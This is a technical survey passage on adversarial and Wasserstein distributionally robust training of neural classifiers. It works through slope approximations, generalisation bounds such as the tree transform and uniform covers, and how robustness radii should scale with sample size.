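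The gains may not be due to the shared budget alone, because the table compares the fine-tuned networks with the same networks before fine-tuning, not with networks that received the same extra training against pointwise attacks. The table also shows the best of eight training configurations for each network. The order-2 accuracies come from the slope-guided attack, and the results of Le and colleagues suggest that a better attack would find many more errors both before and after fine-tuning.

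### Fixed prices and later work

Penalising movement with a fixed weight $\lambda$, instead of fixing the radius, removes the constraint that links the images. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) builds on this penalised form and tests two new methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

The slope formula shows how fixing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ differs from fixing the radius. At order 2, an attacker who moves an input a distance $t$ gains about $s\,t-\lambda t^2$, where $s$ is the slope of the loss at that input. The gain is largest at $t=s/(2\lambda)$, where it is about $s^2/(4\lambda)$. Training with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore penalises the mean square slope, whereas training with a fixed radius penalises the root mean square slope. With $\lambda$ fixed, the effective radius is the root mean square slope divided by $2\lambda$, so it shrinks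 as training flattens the loss. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* avoids fixing $\lambda$ because a given value may not be close to optimal for the intended radius.

*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a result by Fiechtner and Blanchet on *regret*, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds that of the best model for the changed distribution. For the model that minimises the empirical risk, the first-order term of the worst-case regret is zero, because a small change in the distribution raises this model's risk and the lowest achievable risk by the same amount to first order. The second-order term therefore determines how regret grows.

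### Large radii

The derivation above shows that the first-order formula is reliable only if the slope of the loss changes little over a distance of $\varepsilon$. Neural networks often violate this condition at the radii researchers use to test them.

Bai and colleagues encountered the problem when they used the formula to estimate accuracy without running a full attack. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones. If every new error raises an image's loss by $W-C$, an attack that raises the average loss by $\varepsilon\|s\|_{p^*}$ can reduce accuracy by at most

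$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|s\|_{p^*}}{W-C}.$$

For one common type of network, calculating the bounds took about half a second per 100 images, compared with nearly seven minutes for a strong pointwise attack. The estimated lower bound on accuracy was useful at small radii, but at a radius of 8/255 it was invalid for some networks because it exceeded their accuracy under an actual attack.

The assumption behind the estimate is hard to satisfy even at small radii. Bai and colleagues assume that every permitted attack changes the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified images by much less than $\varepsilon$. Shifting all the images by $\varepsilon$ violates this. An image pushed just across the decision boundary also has a much lower loss than a typical misclassified image, so an attacker can cause more errors than the estimate allows.

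### Flat losses

A loss can be nearly flat at a data point and steep a short distance away. One example is a linear classifier with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the signed score and $\|\theta\|_*=100$. A point with signed score 10 is 0.1 from the decision boundary, and the slope of its loss is about 0.0045. For an attack of radius 0.1, the formula multiplies the radius by the slope and gives a penalty of 0.00045. The attack moves the point to the boundary, where the loss is 0.69, so the true penalty is about 1,500 times as large.

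Multiplying all the weights by a large number makes the loss even flatter at correctly classified points without moving the boundary. A small average slope is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the network is very confident. The slope can also overstate the effect of a perturbation when the loss has an upper limit, as the ramp loss does. A point just below the limit may have a steep slope, but its loss can hardly rise any further.

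### The 0–1 loss

The slope of the 0–1 loss is zero except on the decision boundary, where the loss jumps, so the formula says nothing about error rates. Their growth depends instead on how many data points lie near the boundary. Suppose that the distances from correctly classified points to the error region have density $h$ near zero. At infinite order, an attacker reaches all the points within $\varepsilon$, and the error rate rises by about $h\varepsilon$. At a finite order, the attacker moves the nearest points first until the budget runs out, and the error rate rises by about

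$$\Big((p+1)\,(h\varepsilon)^p\Big)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

This is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ at order 2 and to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ at order 1, so no finite order has a first-order formula. With $h=1$, the increases are:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0141 |

The order-2 increase is about 7 times the adversarial increase at the larger radius and 31 times at the smaller one. For a smooth loss with some positive slopes, this ratio approaches a constant as the radius shrinks: the root mean square slope divided by the average slope. The difference between the two notions of robustness can therefore be modest for a network's training loss and very large for its error rate.

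A training loss may rank two networks in the wrong order, as in the earlier cross-entropy example. Le and colleagues prove that such extreme reversals are possible at every positive radius, and for the hinge and logistic losses too. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower estimated robust cross-entropy had the higher estimated robust error rate.

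## Generalisation bounds when the radius is fixed

Adversarial training can make a network robust on its training images without making it equally robust on new ones. Yin and colleagues describe a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist small changes in every pixel. Under attack, it classifies about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images.

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on this gap. Here the radius stays fixed as the sample grows, which suits an attacker whose strength does not depend on the amount of training data. An exact formula for the worst perturbation made such bounds easy to prove for linear classifiers, but deep networks have no such formula.

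### A separate perturbation for each path

Khim and Loh get around this with the *tree transform*, which gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. A simple example is a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\max\{0,\,2x\}-\max\{0,\,x\}.$$

For positive $x$ this equals $x$. Suppose $x=1$, the label is $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A real attacker moves the input to 0.9, and the score falls to 0.9. The tree transform instead lets the attacker give each hidden unit a different input. The first unit raises the score, so it receives 0.9, and the second lowers it, so it receives 1.1. The transformed score is $1.8-1.1=0.7$.

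In a deeper network, every path from a first-layer unit to the output has its own perturbation. If the unit has weights $a$, the worst perturbation changes its input $a^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|a\|_*$, the most an attacker can achieve. The label and the sign of the product of the weights along the rest of the path determine whether it raises or lowers $a^\top x$. Khim and Loh illustrate this with two hidden layers of two units each. This network has four paths, so it needs four perturbed copies of the input, and the copies and their paths form a tree.

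Let $Tf$ be the transformed network. A single perturbation is a special case of one perturbation per path, so if the activation functions never decrease and the loss never rises with the signed score,

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f,(x+w,y)\big)\le\ell(Tf,z).$$

The adversarial risk of $f$ is therefore at most the ordinary risk of $Tf$.

The number of paths is the product of the layer widths, so a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has a billion paths. Khim and Loh consider the computation prohibitive for large networks and suggest restricting the signs of the weights. But the paths share most of their calculations. Each hidden unit needs only two values, one for when a higher output would hurt the classifier and one for when a lower output would. This method is called interval bound propagation, and computing $Tf$ with it takes about twice as much work as computing $f$.

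The transform ignores cancellation between paths. If we replace $2x$ and $x$ in the example with $10x$ and $9x$, the network computes the same function, and a real attacker can still lower the score only to 0.9. But the transformed score is $9-9.9=-0.9$, which counts as an error. The tree loss therefore depends on both the function and how the weights represent it. It is exact when the same perturbation is worst for every path, for example when all weights are positive and the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

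### Khim and Loh's bound term by term

Their Corollary 2 applies to networks with $k$ hidden layers and weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_{k+1}$. Let $V$ bound the product of the largest row sums of absolute weights in the layers after the first. Let the rows of the first layer have Euclidean length at most $M$ and dual norm at most $M_*$, and let the inputs have length at most $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network satisfies

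$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f,z_i)+\varepsilon M_*V\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i+\frac{2V(MR+\varepsilon M_*)\big(1+\sqrt{2k\ln2}\big)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The loss is the cross-entropy $\log_2(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the signed score. The rate $g_i$ is how fast this loss falls as the score rises, at the transformed score of data point $i$. In the second term, the norms of the particular network can replace the limits $M_*$ and $V$.

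The second term is the penalty. The transform changes the input of each first-layer unit by at most $\varepsilon M_*$, and later layers can magnify the change by a factor of at most $V$. Because the loss is convex, it rises by at most the change in the score times the rate $g_i$. This rate is small for points that the network still classifies confidently after the transform, so the penalty is smaller on data that the network handles robustly, as it was for the hinge loss.

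The third term comes from removing the layers one at a time, using a technique that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir developed for ordinary networks. Each layer contributes its largest row sum as a factor, and depth enters only through its square root. This leaves a linear function of the input plus a shift of size $\varepsilon M_*$, so the attack adds a term that decays like $n^{-1/2}$.

As an example, take a network with two hidden layers, $V=4$, $M=M_*=R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose every training point has a signed score of 3, which the transform lowers to 2.6.

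| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss on the sample | 0.070 |
| Penalty on the sample | 0.040 |
| Complexity of the networks without an attack | 0.213 |
| Extra complexity from the attack | 0.021 |
| Allowance for an unlucky sample | 0.041 |
| Total | 0.385 |

With 95% confidence, an attacker can cause errors on at most 39% of new inputs. The attack accounts for only 0.061 of the total.

The published statement equates the adversarial risk with the risk of $Tf$, but the transform gives only an upper bound. As with the hinge loss, the proof covers the loss capped at 1, which is enough to bound the error rate. The formula for $g_i$ is for natural logarithms, so it must be multiplied by 1.44 for the base-2 loss, as in the table.

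Typical networks have much larger norms than this example. Their weights often start as independent normal variables with variance $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to the layer. For $m=1{,}000$, the absolute values of the weights in a row then sum to about 36. Two such layers after the first make $V$ about 1,300, and the bound is far above 1 even with 50,000 images. For $K$ labels instead of two, Khim and Loh's bound also multiplies the complexity by a factor proportional to $K$.

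### Other surrogate losses

Yin and colleagues also replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound, a *surrogate loss*. They derive it from a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang devised for networks with one hidden layer. With this loss, the attack adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon b_1b_2/\sqrt n$ to the generalisation bound. Here $b_1$ limits the sum of all absolute weights in the first layer, and $b_2$ limits the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors in the output layer. The number of inputs appears only in a logarithm.

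Khim and Loh compare the two surrogates on small networks with three labels. They show that the tree loss can be lower. They give another example to show that the semidefinite loss can be lower, in which they subtract $79\varepsilon$ from the margin for the semidefinite loss and $99\varepsilon$ for the tree loss. But the semidefinite loss is defined by a maximum over all three labels, and the first label gives $132\varepsilon$, so the tree loss is lower in this example too.

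Surrogate bounds are valid guarantees for new data, but they don't show how much the adversarial risk differs between the sample and new data. They compare the adversarial risk on new data with the surrogate loss on the sample, which may be much higher than the adversarial loss on the sample.

### Bounding the adversarial loss directly

Awasthi and colleagues avoid surrogates for networks with one hidden layer. For $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, their general bound contains the factor

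$$1+\sqrt{d(m+1)\ln36}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, and a network with 1,000 hidden units, this factor is about 3,300. Another bound, for ReLU networks, replaces this factor with the number of on/off patterns that attacked data points can produce in the hidden units. Under further assumptions, one part of this count is at most $m$ raised to a power of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. This limit does not depend on $d$, but it may be enormous at small radii.

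Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, prove a bound for the adversarial loss of networks of any depth. Let layer $i$ have *spectral norm* at most $s_i$, meaning that it stretches no vector by more than this factor, and let its absolute weights sum to at most $a_i$. If the loss and the activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, the adversarial risk on new data exceeds that on the sample by at most the order of

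$$\frac{\tilde B}{\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The number $\tilde B$ is the greatest Euclidean length of an attacked input. Replacing it with the greatest length of an ordinary input gives a bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 for networks without an attacker.

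The proof uses a *cover*, a finite list of networks such that every network in the class is close to one on the list. A shorter list means lower complexity. To compare the worst-case losses of two networks $f$ and $g$ at a data point, suppose that $f$ has the higher worst-case loss and attains it at $x'$. The worst-case loss of $g$ is at least its loss at $x'$, so the two worst-case losses differ by at most the difference between the ordinary losses of $f$ and $g$ at $x'$.

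This removes the maximisation, but $x'$ depends on both networks. The list must therefore contain a network that is close to $f$ at every input the attacker might choose. Xiao and colleagues introduce a *uniform cover* for this. The approximating weights can depend on the input under their definition, but must be fixed before the input in their proof. The same technique yields weights that work for every input. A matrix whose absolute entries sum to $a$ is an average of matrices with a single nonzero entry of $a$ or $-a$, together with the zero matrix if needed. The average of some $N$ of these differs from the original by at most $a/\sqrt N$ in Euclidean length, so for every input it changes the layer's output by at most $a/\sqrt N$ times the input's length. There are about $(2dm)^N$ possible choices, and the logarithm of this number grows only logarithmically with the width and the number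 of inputs.

| Bound | Hidden layers | Loss measured on the sample | Explicit growth with $d$ and $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | Any number | Tree loss | None |
| Yin and colleagues | One | Semidefinite loss | Logarithmic |
| Awasthi and colleagues, general bound | One | Adversarial loss | $\sqrt{dm}$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | Any number | Adversarial loss | Logarithmic, apart from $\tilde B$ |

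The last column can mislead, because the norms in the bounds may also grow with the width. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer of random weights, scaled as above, has a spectral norm of about 3, but the absolute values of its weights sum to about 36,000. The bound of Xiao and colleagues is therefore also far above 1 for such networks.

### Does the number of inputs matter?

Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound that seems to conflict with this logarithmic growth. If the product of the spectral norms is at most $r$ and an attacker may change every input coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case scores is at least a constant times

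$$\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\big(B_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big),$$

where $B_2$ is the root mean square length of the inputs. They contrast the factor $\sqrt d$ with the logarithmic dependence of ordinary bounds. But those bounds also limit other norms of the weights, so they apply to a smaller class of networks.

The two results are consistent because $\tilde B$ contains the same factor. Changing each of $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$ moves an input by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The length of an image also grows with $\sqrt d$, and is 27.7 if its pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. The attack therefore increases the length by only about 6%, and the complexity term in the bound of Xiao and colleagues increases by the same proportion.

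The factor $\sqrt d$ can sometimes be avoided. For a single linear layer, the bound of Xiao and colleagues adds a term of order $a\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ for the attack. The linear theory adds only a term of order $a\,\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, because the dual norm for this attack is the sum of the absolute weights.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the best known upper bounds on the standard and robust generalisation gaps are nearly identical. They conclude that the two kinds of generalisation have nearly identical complexity, but this doesn't follow, because the actual gaps may still differ substantially. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues constructed a problem in which a learner must separate two spherical Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions. As Yin and colleagues recount, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy takes a number proportional to $\sqrt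 d$. The bounds above also can't explain the fall from 96% to 47%, since they are too loose to rule out a similar fall without an attack.

### A shared budget and the price of movement

At finite order, the dual formula lets us treat each data point separately by putting a price $\lambda$ on movement. Let

$$\varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(f,z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\}.$$

The best price for the sample $P_n$ is also a permissible price for the true distribution $P$, and the budget term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the same for both. Hence

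$$R_p(\varepsilon;P)-R_p(\varepsilon;P_n)\le\sup_\lambda\big\{\mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi_\lambda-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_\lambda\big\}.$$

The problem is now the standard one of comparing empirical averages with their expectations, with the dual multiplier as an additional parameter. The radius matters only through the range of multipliers that the supremum must cover.

The bound that Lee and Raginsky published in 2018 has the peculiar feature that it improves as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. This happens because a larger radius shrinks the range of dual multipliers $\lambda$ that the bound has to cover. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $R_p(\varepsilon)$ exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\varepsilon$. The excess is also at least $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ at the optimal $\lambda$, since the attacker can leave every point in place. The optimal $\lambda$ is therefore at most $L/\varepsilon^{p-1}$.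 The length of the range is a factor in one of the bound's error terms, so that term is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^{p-1}\sqrt n)$.

If $\varepsilon=8/255$ and no two inputs are more than 1 apart, the factor $1/\varepsilon^{p-1}$ is 1 at order 1, about 32 at order 2 and about 32,000 at order 4. The factor grows without limit as $p$ increases, but the Wasserstein risk approaches the adversarial risk, whose bounds have no such factor, so it must come from the method of proof.

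Birrell and Shen (2026) remove it for all orders above 1 in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. When the penalty $\lambda$ for moving points is very large, no attacker moves a point far, so $\varphi_\lambda$ is almost the ordinary loss. They therefore need to examine values of $\lambda$ only up to a level that depends on the desired accuracy and not on the radius. The number of values to examine grows like the $p$-th power of the inverse accuracy, which they compare to adding $p$ dimensions to the class of models. They also show that, with high probability, a robustly trained model has nearly the lowest achievable robust risk on new data.

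Birrell and Shen's results also cover attacks that combine the two notions of robustness. Each input may move up to a set distance without restriction, and only movement beyond that distance counts towards a limit shared by all inputs. Setting the distance to zero gives Wasserstein robust risk, and forbidding any movement beyond it gives adversarial risk. They report that in earlier experiments, training against such attacks improved robustness. In a further result for classification, the attacker may also change how often different data points occur.

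### One extra parameter at every order

Spacing the prices differently removes the dependence on $p$ as well. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the inputs form a convex set in which no two points are more than $D$ apart. Write the price as $\lambda=\tau^{-p}$. A move longer than $\tau$ then incurs a penalty above 1, so it never pays. If $G_z(t)$ is the worst loss within distance $t$ of $z$, then

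$$\varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{0\le u\le1}\big\{G_z(\tau u)-u^p\big\}.$$

Since $G_z$ rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, changing $\tau$ by a small amount changes $\varphi_\lambda$ by at most $L$ times that amount, whatever the order. Evenly spaced values of $\tau$ up to $D$ and evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ below $D^{-p}$, about $(LD+1)/(2\eta)$ in total, are therefore enough to approximate every $\varphi_\lambda$ to within $\eta$. Searching over $\lambda$ is like adding a single parameter to the model, at every order and every radius.

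The added error is small for a fixed network tested on 10,000 new data points. Let $D=1$ and $L=100$, so that the loss may rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01. With $\eta=0.001$, the list has about 50,500 values of the dual multiplier. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the finite-order robust risk on the test set is within 0.029 of its true value at all radii at once. For adversarial risk, the margin of error is 0.014 at a single radius and about 0.029 at all radii at once. So at a fixed radius, estimating a finite-order risk is not much harder than estimating the adversarial risk.

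If the network is chosen using the same sample, the bound also depends on the complexity of the class. The comparison behind the bound of Xiao and colleagues still works when movement is penalised, because both networks incur the same penalty for a move to the same destination. But the destination may now be any permitted input. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the longest permitted CIFAR-10 image has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, twice that of the image considered above. A finite order therefore roughly doubles the complexity term, whereas the pointwise attack increased it by 6%.

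### Estimating the slopes

The slope formula shows where the extra estimation error comes from when the radius is small. For $p\ge2$ and a gradient that changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, applying the formula to both distributions gives

$$R_p(\varepsilon;P)-R_p(\varepsilon;P_n)\approx\big[R_p(0;P)-R_p(0;P_n)\big]+\varepsilon\big[\|s\|_{p^*,P}-\|s\|_{p^*,P_n}\big],$$

with an error of at most $H\varepsilon^2$. The first bracket is the ordinary generalisation gap. The second is the error in estimating the average slope at infinite order, or the root mean square slope at order 2. A uniform guarantee for a class of networks therefore has to control the complexity of their slopes as well as that of their losses.

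Suppose a fixed network's loss has slope 10 at 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. The average slope is 0.1 and the root mean square slope is 1. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error is about 0.01 for the average and 0.05 for the root mean square. The order-2 penalty thus has five times the estimation error of the adversarial penalty, but half the error relative to its size.

At a fixed radius, the remainder $H\varepsilon^2$ does not shrink as the sample grows, so this approximation cannot replace the bounds above. It is most useful when the radius decreases as the sample size increases.

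### From a finite order to an adversarial guarantee

Since $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ never exceeds $R_p$ at the same radius, any finite-order generalisation bound also bounds the adversarial risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon;P)\le R_p(\varepsilon;P)\le R_p(\varepsilon;P_n)+\text{estimation error}.$$

The estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, but the difference between $R_p(\varepsilon;P_n)$ and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon;P_n)$ generally does not. For the CIFAR-10 network that Le and colleagues attacked, any upper bound on the adversarial error rate based on the order-2 risk on the test images would be at least 75%, although the strongest pointwise attack they tried caused errors on only 44% of them.

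Using a smaller Wasserstein radius does not tighten the bound on adversarial risk. For a non-negative loss and a radius $\varepsilon'<\varepsilon$, the earlier inequality gives $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le(\varepsilon/\varepsilon')^pR_p(\varepsilon')$. The right-hand side is never smaller than $R_p(\varepsilon)$, because $R_p$ is concave in the $p$-th power of the radius.

Raising the order helps because, for a bounded loss, it brings the finite-order risk close to the adversarial risk at a slightly larger radius. The search over dual multipliers adds no more to the bound at a high order than at a low one, so the guarantee weakens little. But a learner who cares only about adversarial risk can bound it directly, with a smaller complexity term and no such search.

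## Generalisation bounds when the radius is set by the sample size

A learner with no attacker to fear may still use robust training, because a model fitted to a sample usually has a lower loss there than on new data. The learner then wants a radius at which the robust risk on the sample is at least the ordinary risk on new data,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\;\le\;R_p(\varepsilon;P_n),$$

for whichever model the training selects. The radius should shrink as the sample grows, because a larger sample needs less correction.

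### Two clusters

Suppose the true distribution $P$ puts half its probability at −1 and half at +1, and 55 of 100 sample points fall at +1. Turning the sample distribution into $P$ requires moving 5% of the probability a distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between them is therefore $2\times0.05^{1/p}$, which is 0.1 at order 1, 0.447 at order 2 and 2 at infinite order. An order-1 ball of radius 0.1 around the sample distribution contains $P$, but an adversarial ball, which has infinite order, needs a radius of 2, the full width of the data.

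The sample in this example is typical. The share of points at +1 has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is exactly 0.05 for 100 points. The typical distance is therefore

$$2\Big(\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\Big)^{1/p},$$

which shrinks like $n^{-1/(2p)}$.

| Sample size | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.946 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.532 | 2 |
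| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.299 | 2 |

At infinite order, the distance stays at 2 unless the sample splits exactly in half, because there is a gap between the clusters. If the true distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, many points can each shift a little to correct a surplus on one side, and the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ at every order. With 100 points, it averages about 0.03 at order 1 and 0.09 at infinite order.

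### Covering the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first guarantee of this kind in 2018. If the ball around the sample contains $P$, the robust risk is a supremum over a set that includes $P$, so the inequality above holds. It holds for all models at once, however many there are, because the argument doesn't depend on the model. The learner therefore needs only a radius that exceeds $W_p(P_n,P)$ with high probability.

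In $d$ dimensions that radius is of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ at order 1, as Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recounts. A volume argument shows why it shrinks so slowly. Let $P$ be uniform on the unit cube, and measure movement by the largest change in any coordinate. The part of the cube within distance $r$ of a given sample point has volume at most $(2r)^d$. For $r=\tfrac14n^{-1/d}$, the $n$ sample points together reach at most

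$$n\,(2r)^d=2^{-d}\le\tfrac12$$

of the cube. At least half the probability must travel farther than $r$, so $W_1(P_n,P)\ge\tfrac18n^{-1/d}$. The distances at higher orders are at least as large.

In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as much data. If colour images with 3,072 pixel values were uniformly distributed on the cube, almost all the probability would lie more than 0.49 from every image in a sample of 50,000. That distance is over 15 times the radius of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Real images are far from uniform, so this example exaggerates the problem, but a ball that is certain to contain the true distribution is usually too large to be useful.

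Differences in label frequencies can also keep the true distribution outside the ball. If points with different labels are infinitely far apart, and 55% of the sample has a label whose true frequency is 50%, then no Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the true distribution, whatever the order or radius. Coverage therefore requires a finite distance between points with different labels. A linear classifier without an intercept avoids this requirement because its loss depends only on $\theta^\top(yx)$, so the learner can treat $yx$ as the data point and leave out the label.

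### A radius for the loss

Coverage gives a bound that holds for every possible loss, but the learner only needs one that holds for the losses of the available models. Comparing two models on the two-cluster sample shows how much difference this makes.

In the first case, the points are outcomes and the model predicts 1 for all of them. Its average absolute error is 0.9 on the sample and 1 under the true distribution. An attacker who can move every outcome by 0.1 can raise every error by 0.1, so the adversarial risk at radius 0.1 is 1, which equals the true risk. The guarantee therefore holds, although the adversarial ball is far too small to contain the true distribution.

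In the second example, the points are inputs with the same label, and a classifier errs on every input at or below 0. Its error rate is 0.45 on the sample and 0.5 under the true distribution. The correctly classified points all lie at distance 1 from the error region, so an attacker with a shared budget can raise the error rate by up to $\varepsilon^p$. The robust risk therefore reaches the true error rate only when $\varepsilon\ge0.05^{1/p}$.

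| Order | Radius that contains the truth | Radius needed for the absolute error | Radius needed for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.1 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.946 | 0.1 | 0.473 |
| ∞ | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The absolute error has a slope of 1 at every data point, so small movements of the data are enough to account for its sampling error at every order. The classifier's loss is flat at both clusters, so its sampling error comes entirely from the difference in loss between them, which only long movements can account for. At finite orders above 1, the radius for this loss must therefore shrink as slowly as the radius for coverage, and at infinite order it does not shrink at all.

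Blanchet and coauthors relaxed coverage in another way, requiring only that the ball contain some distribution for which the truly best model is optimal. For example, if the task is to predict the mean, and the sample mean is 0.1 but the true mean is 0, then shifting every point down by 0.1 produces a distribution with mean 0, so a radius of 0.1 is enough at every order. In their theory the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, but Gao points out that the result is asymptotic, with the dimension fixed while the sample grows.

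### Why slopes can control sampling error

Gao wanted a finite-sample guarantee with the same rate. For a single fixed model, the gap between true and sample risk is typically of order $n^{-1/2}$. The penalty only has to exceed this gap, and a penalty of about $\varepsilon$ times a slope can do so with $\varepsilon$ of order $n^{-1/2}$. But the slopes at the data may be unrelated to the gap, as with the classifier, so Gao needs a condition on the true distribution.

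The condition is a *transport inequality*. A distribution $P$ satisfies $T_p(\tau)$ if, for every distribution $Q$,

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)} .$$

The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(dQ/dP)$ under $Q$. It measures how easily one can tell from a sample that it came from $Q$ rather than $P$. The inequality rules out distributions that are hard to tell from $P$ but far from it.

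The condition is mild at order 1, where it holds exactly when the tails of $P$ are at least as light as those of some normal distribution. If no two points are more than $D$ apart, we can take $\tau=D^2/2$. This is because, by Pinsker's inequality, at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ of the probability has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$, and none of it has to move farther than $D$. For the two clusters this gives $\tau=2$.

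The two clusters violate the inequality at every order above 1. Shifting a small share $m$ of the probability from one cluster to the other gives a relative entropy of about $2m^2$, so the right-hand side is proportional to $m$. The left-hand side is $2m^{1/p}$, which is much larger when $m$ is small. Normal distributions have no gap like the one between the clusters, and they satisfy the inequality at order 2.

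The proof at order 1 takes only a few lines. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For any $s>0$, a standard identity for exponential averages gives

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{s(\mathbb{E}_P\ell-\ell)}=\sup_Q\big\{s(\mathbb{E}_P\ell-\mathbb{E}_Q\ell)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}.$$

The difference in expected loss is at most $L\,W_1(Q,P)$, and by the transport inequality the relative entropy is at least $W_1(Q,P)^2/\tau$. The right-hand side is therefore at most

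$$\sup_{r\ge0}\Big\{sLr-\frac{r^2}{\tau}\Big\}=\frac{\tau L^2s^2}{4}.$$

Chernoff's method turns this into a bound on the probability of an unlucky sample. The true risk exceeds the sample risk by more than $a$ with probability at most $e^{-na^2/(\tau L^2)}$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\ell+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

If the order-1 penalty is exactly $\varepsilon L$, the right-hand side is the order-1 robust risk at radius $\sqrt{\tau\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, a formula that does not involve the dimension of the data. With $\tau=2$ and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.245 for 100 data points and 0.0245 for 10,000.

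Gao's Theorem 1 extends the argument to orders up to 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample risk is at least the lowest risk under any distribution within the same radius of $P$. The extension works because, at these orders, the largest possible reduction in risk is a concave function of the squared radius.

This bound involves perturbations of the unknown $P$ that lower the loss, but a learner can compute only the largest increase in loss from perturbing the sample. By the slope formula, the decrease and the increase are nearly equal at small radii if the sample slopes are close to the true ones. At order 2, the difference between them adds an error of order $1/n$ for smooth losses, which is small compared with a penalty of order $n^{-1/2}$.

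### From one model to many

Training can produce any of many models, so the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to list $N$ models such that every available model is within distance $1/n$ of a listed one. Dividing the failure probability among the listed models changes $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $\ln(N/\delta)$. With $k$ parameters, $\ln N$ is at most of order $k\ln n$, so the radius is about $\sqrt{k/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

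The radius thus depends on the number of parameters instead of the dimension of the data, and this dependence is much milder because the number of parameters is not in the exponent. But the radius can still be large. For 10,000 data points, $\tau=2$ and 100 parameters in a set of diameter 2, it grows from 0.0245 to 0.46. With a million parameters it would be about 46, even though this $\tau$ allows for data in which no two points are more than 2 apart.

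Gao obtains smaller radii by sorting models according to their slopes. Models with small Lipschitz constants form a less complex class, so the bound can charge each model in proportion to its own Lipschitz constant. Consider the hinge loss of linear classifiers without an intercept, with inputs of Euclidean length at most 1 and weights of length at most 2. With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, Gao's result gives

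$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\le\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\ell+0.114\,\|\theta\|_2+0.0006,$$

whatever the number of inputs. Apart from the last term, the right-hand side is the order-1 robust risk at radius 0.114. The earlier order-1 bound for the same class allowed 0.162 for estimation error, whichever classifier the learner chose. The new allowance is 0.228 for a classifier with weights of length 2 and 0.115 for one with weights of length 1. So the bound gives a reason to prefer small weights, which is what the penalty encourages.

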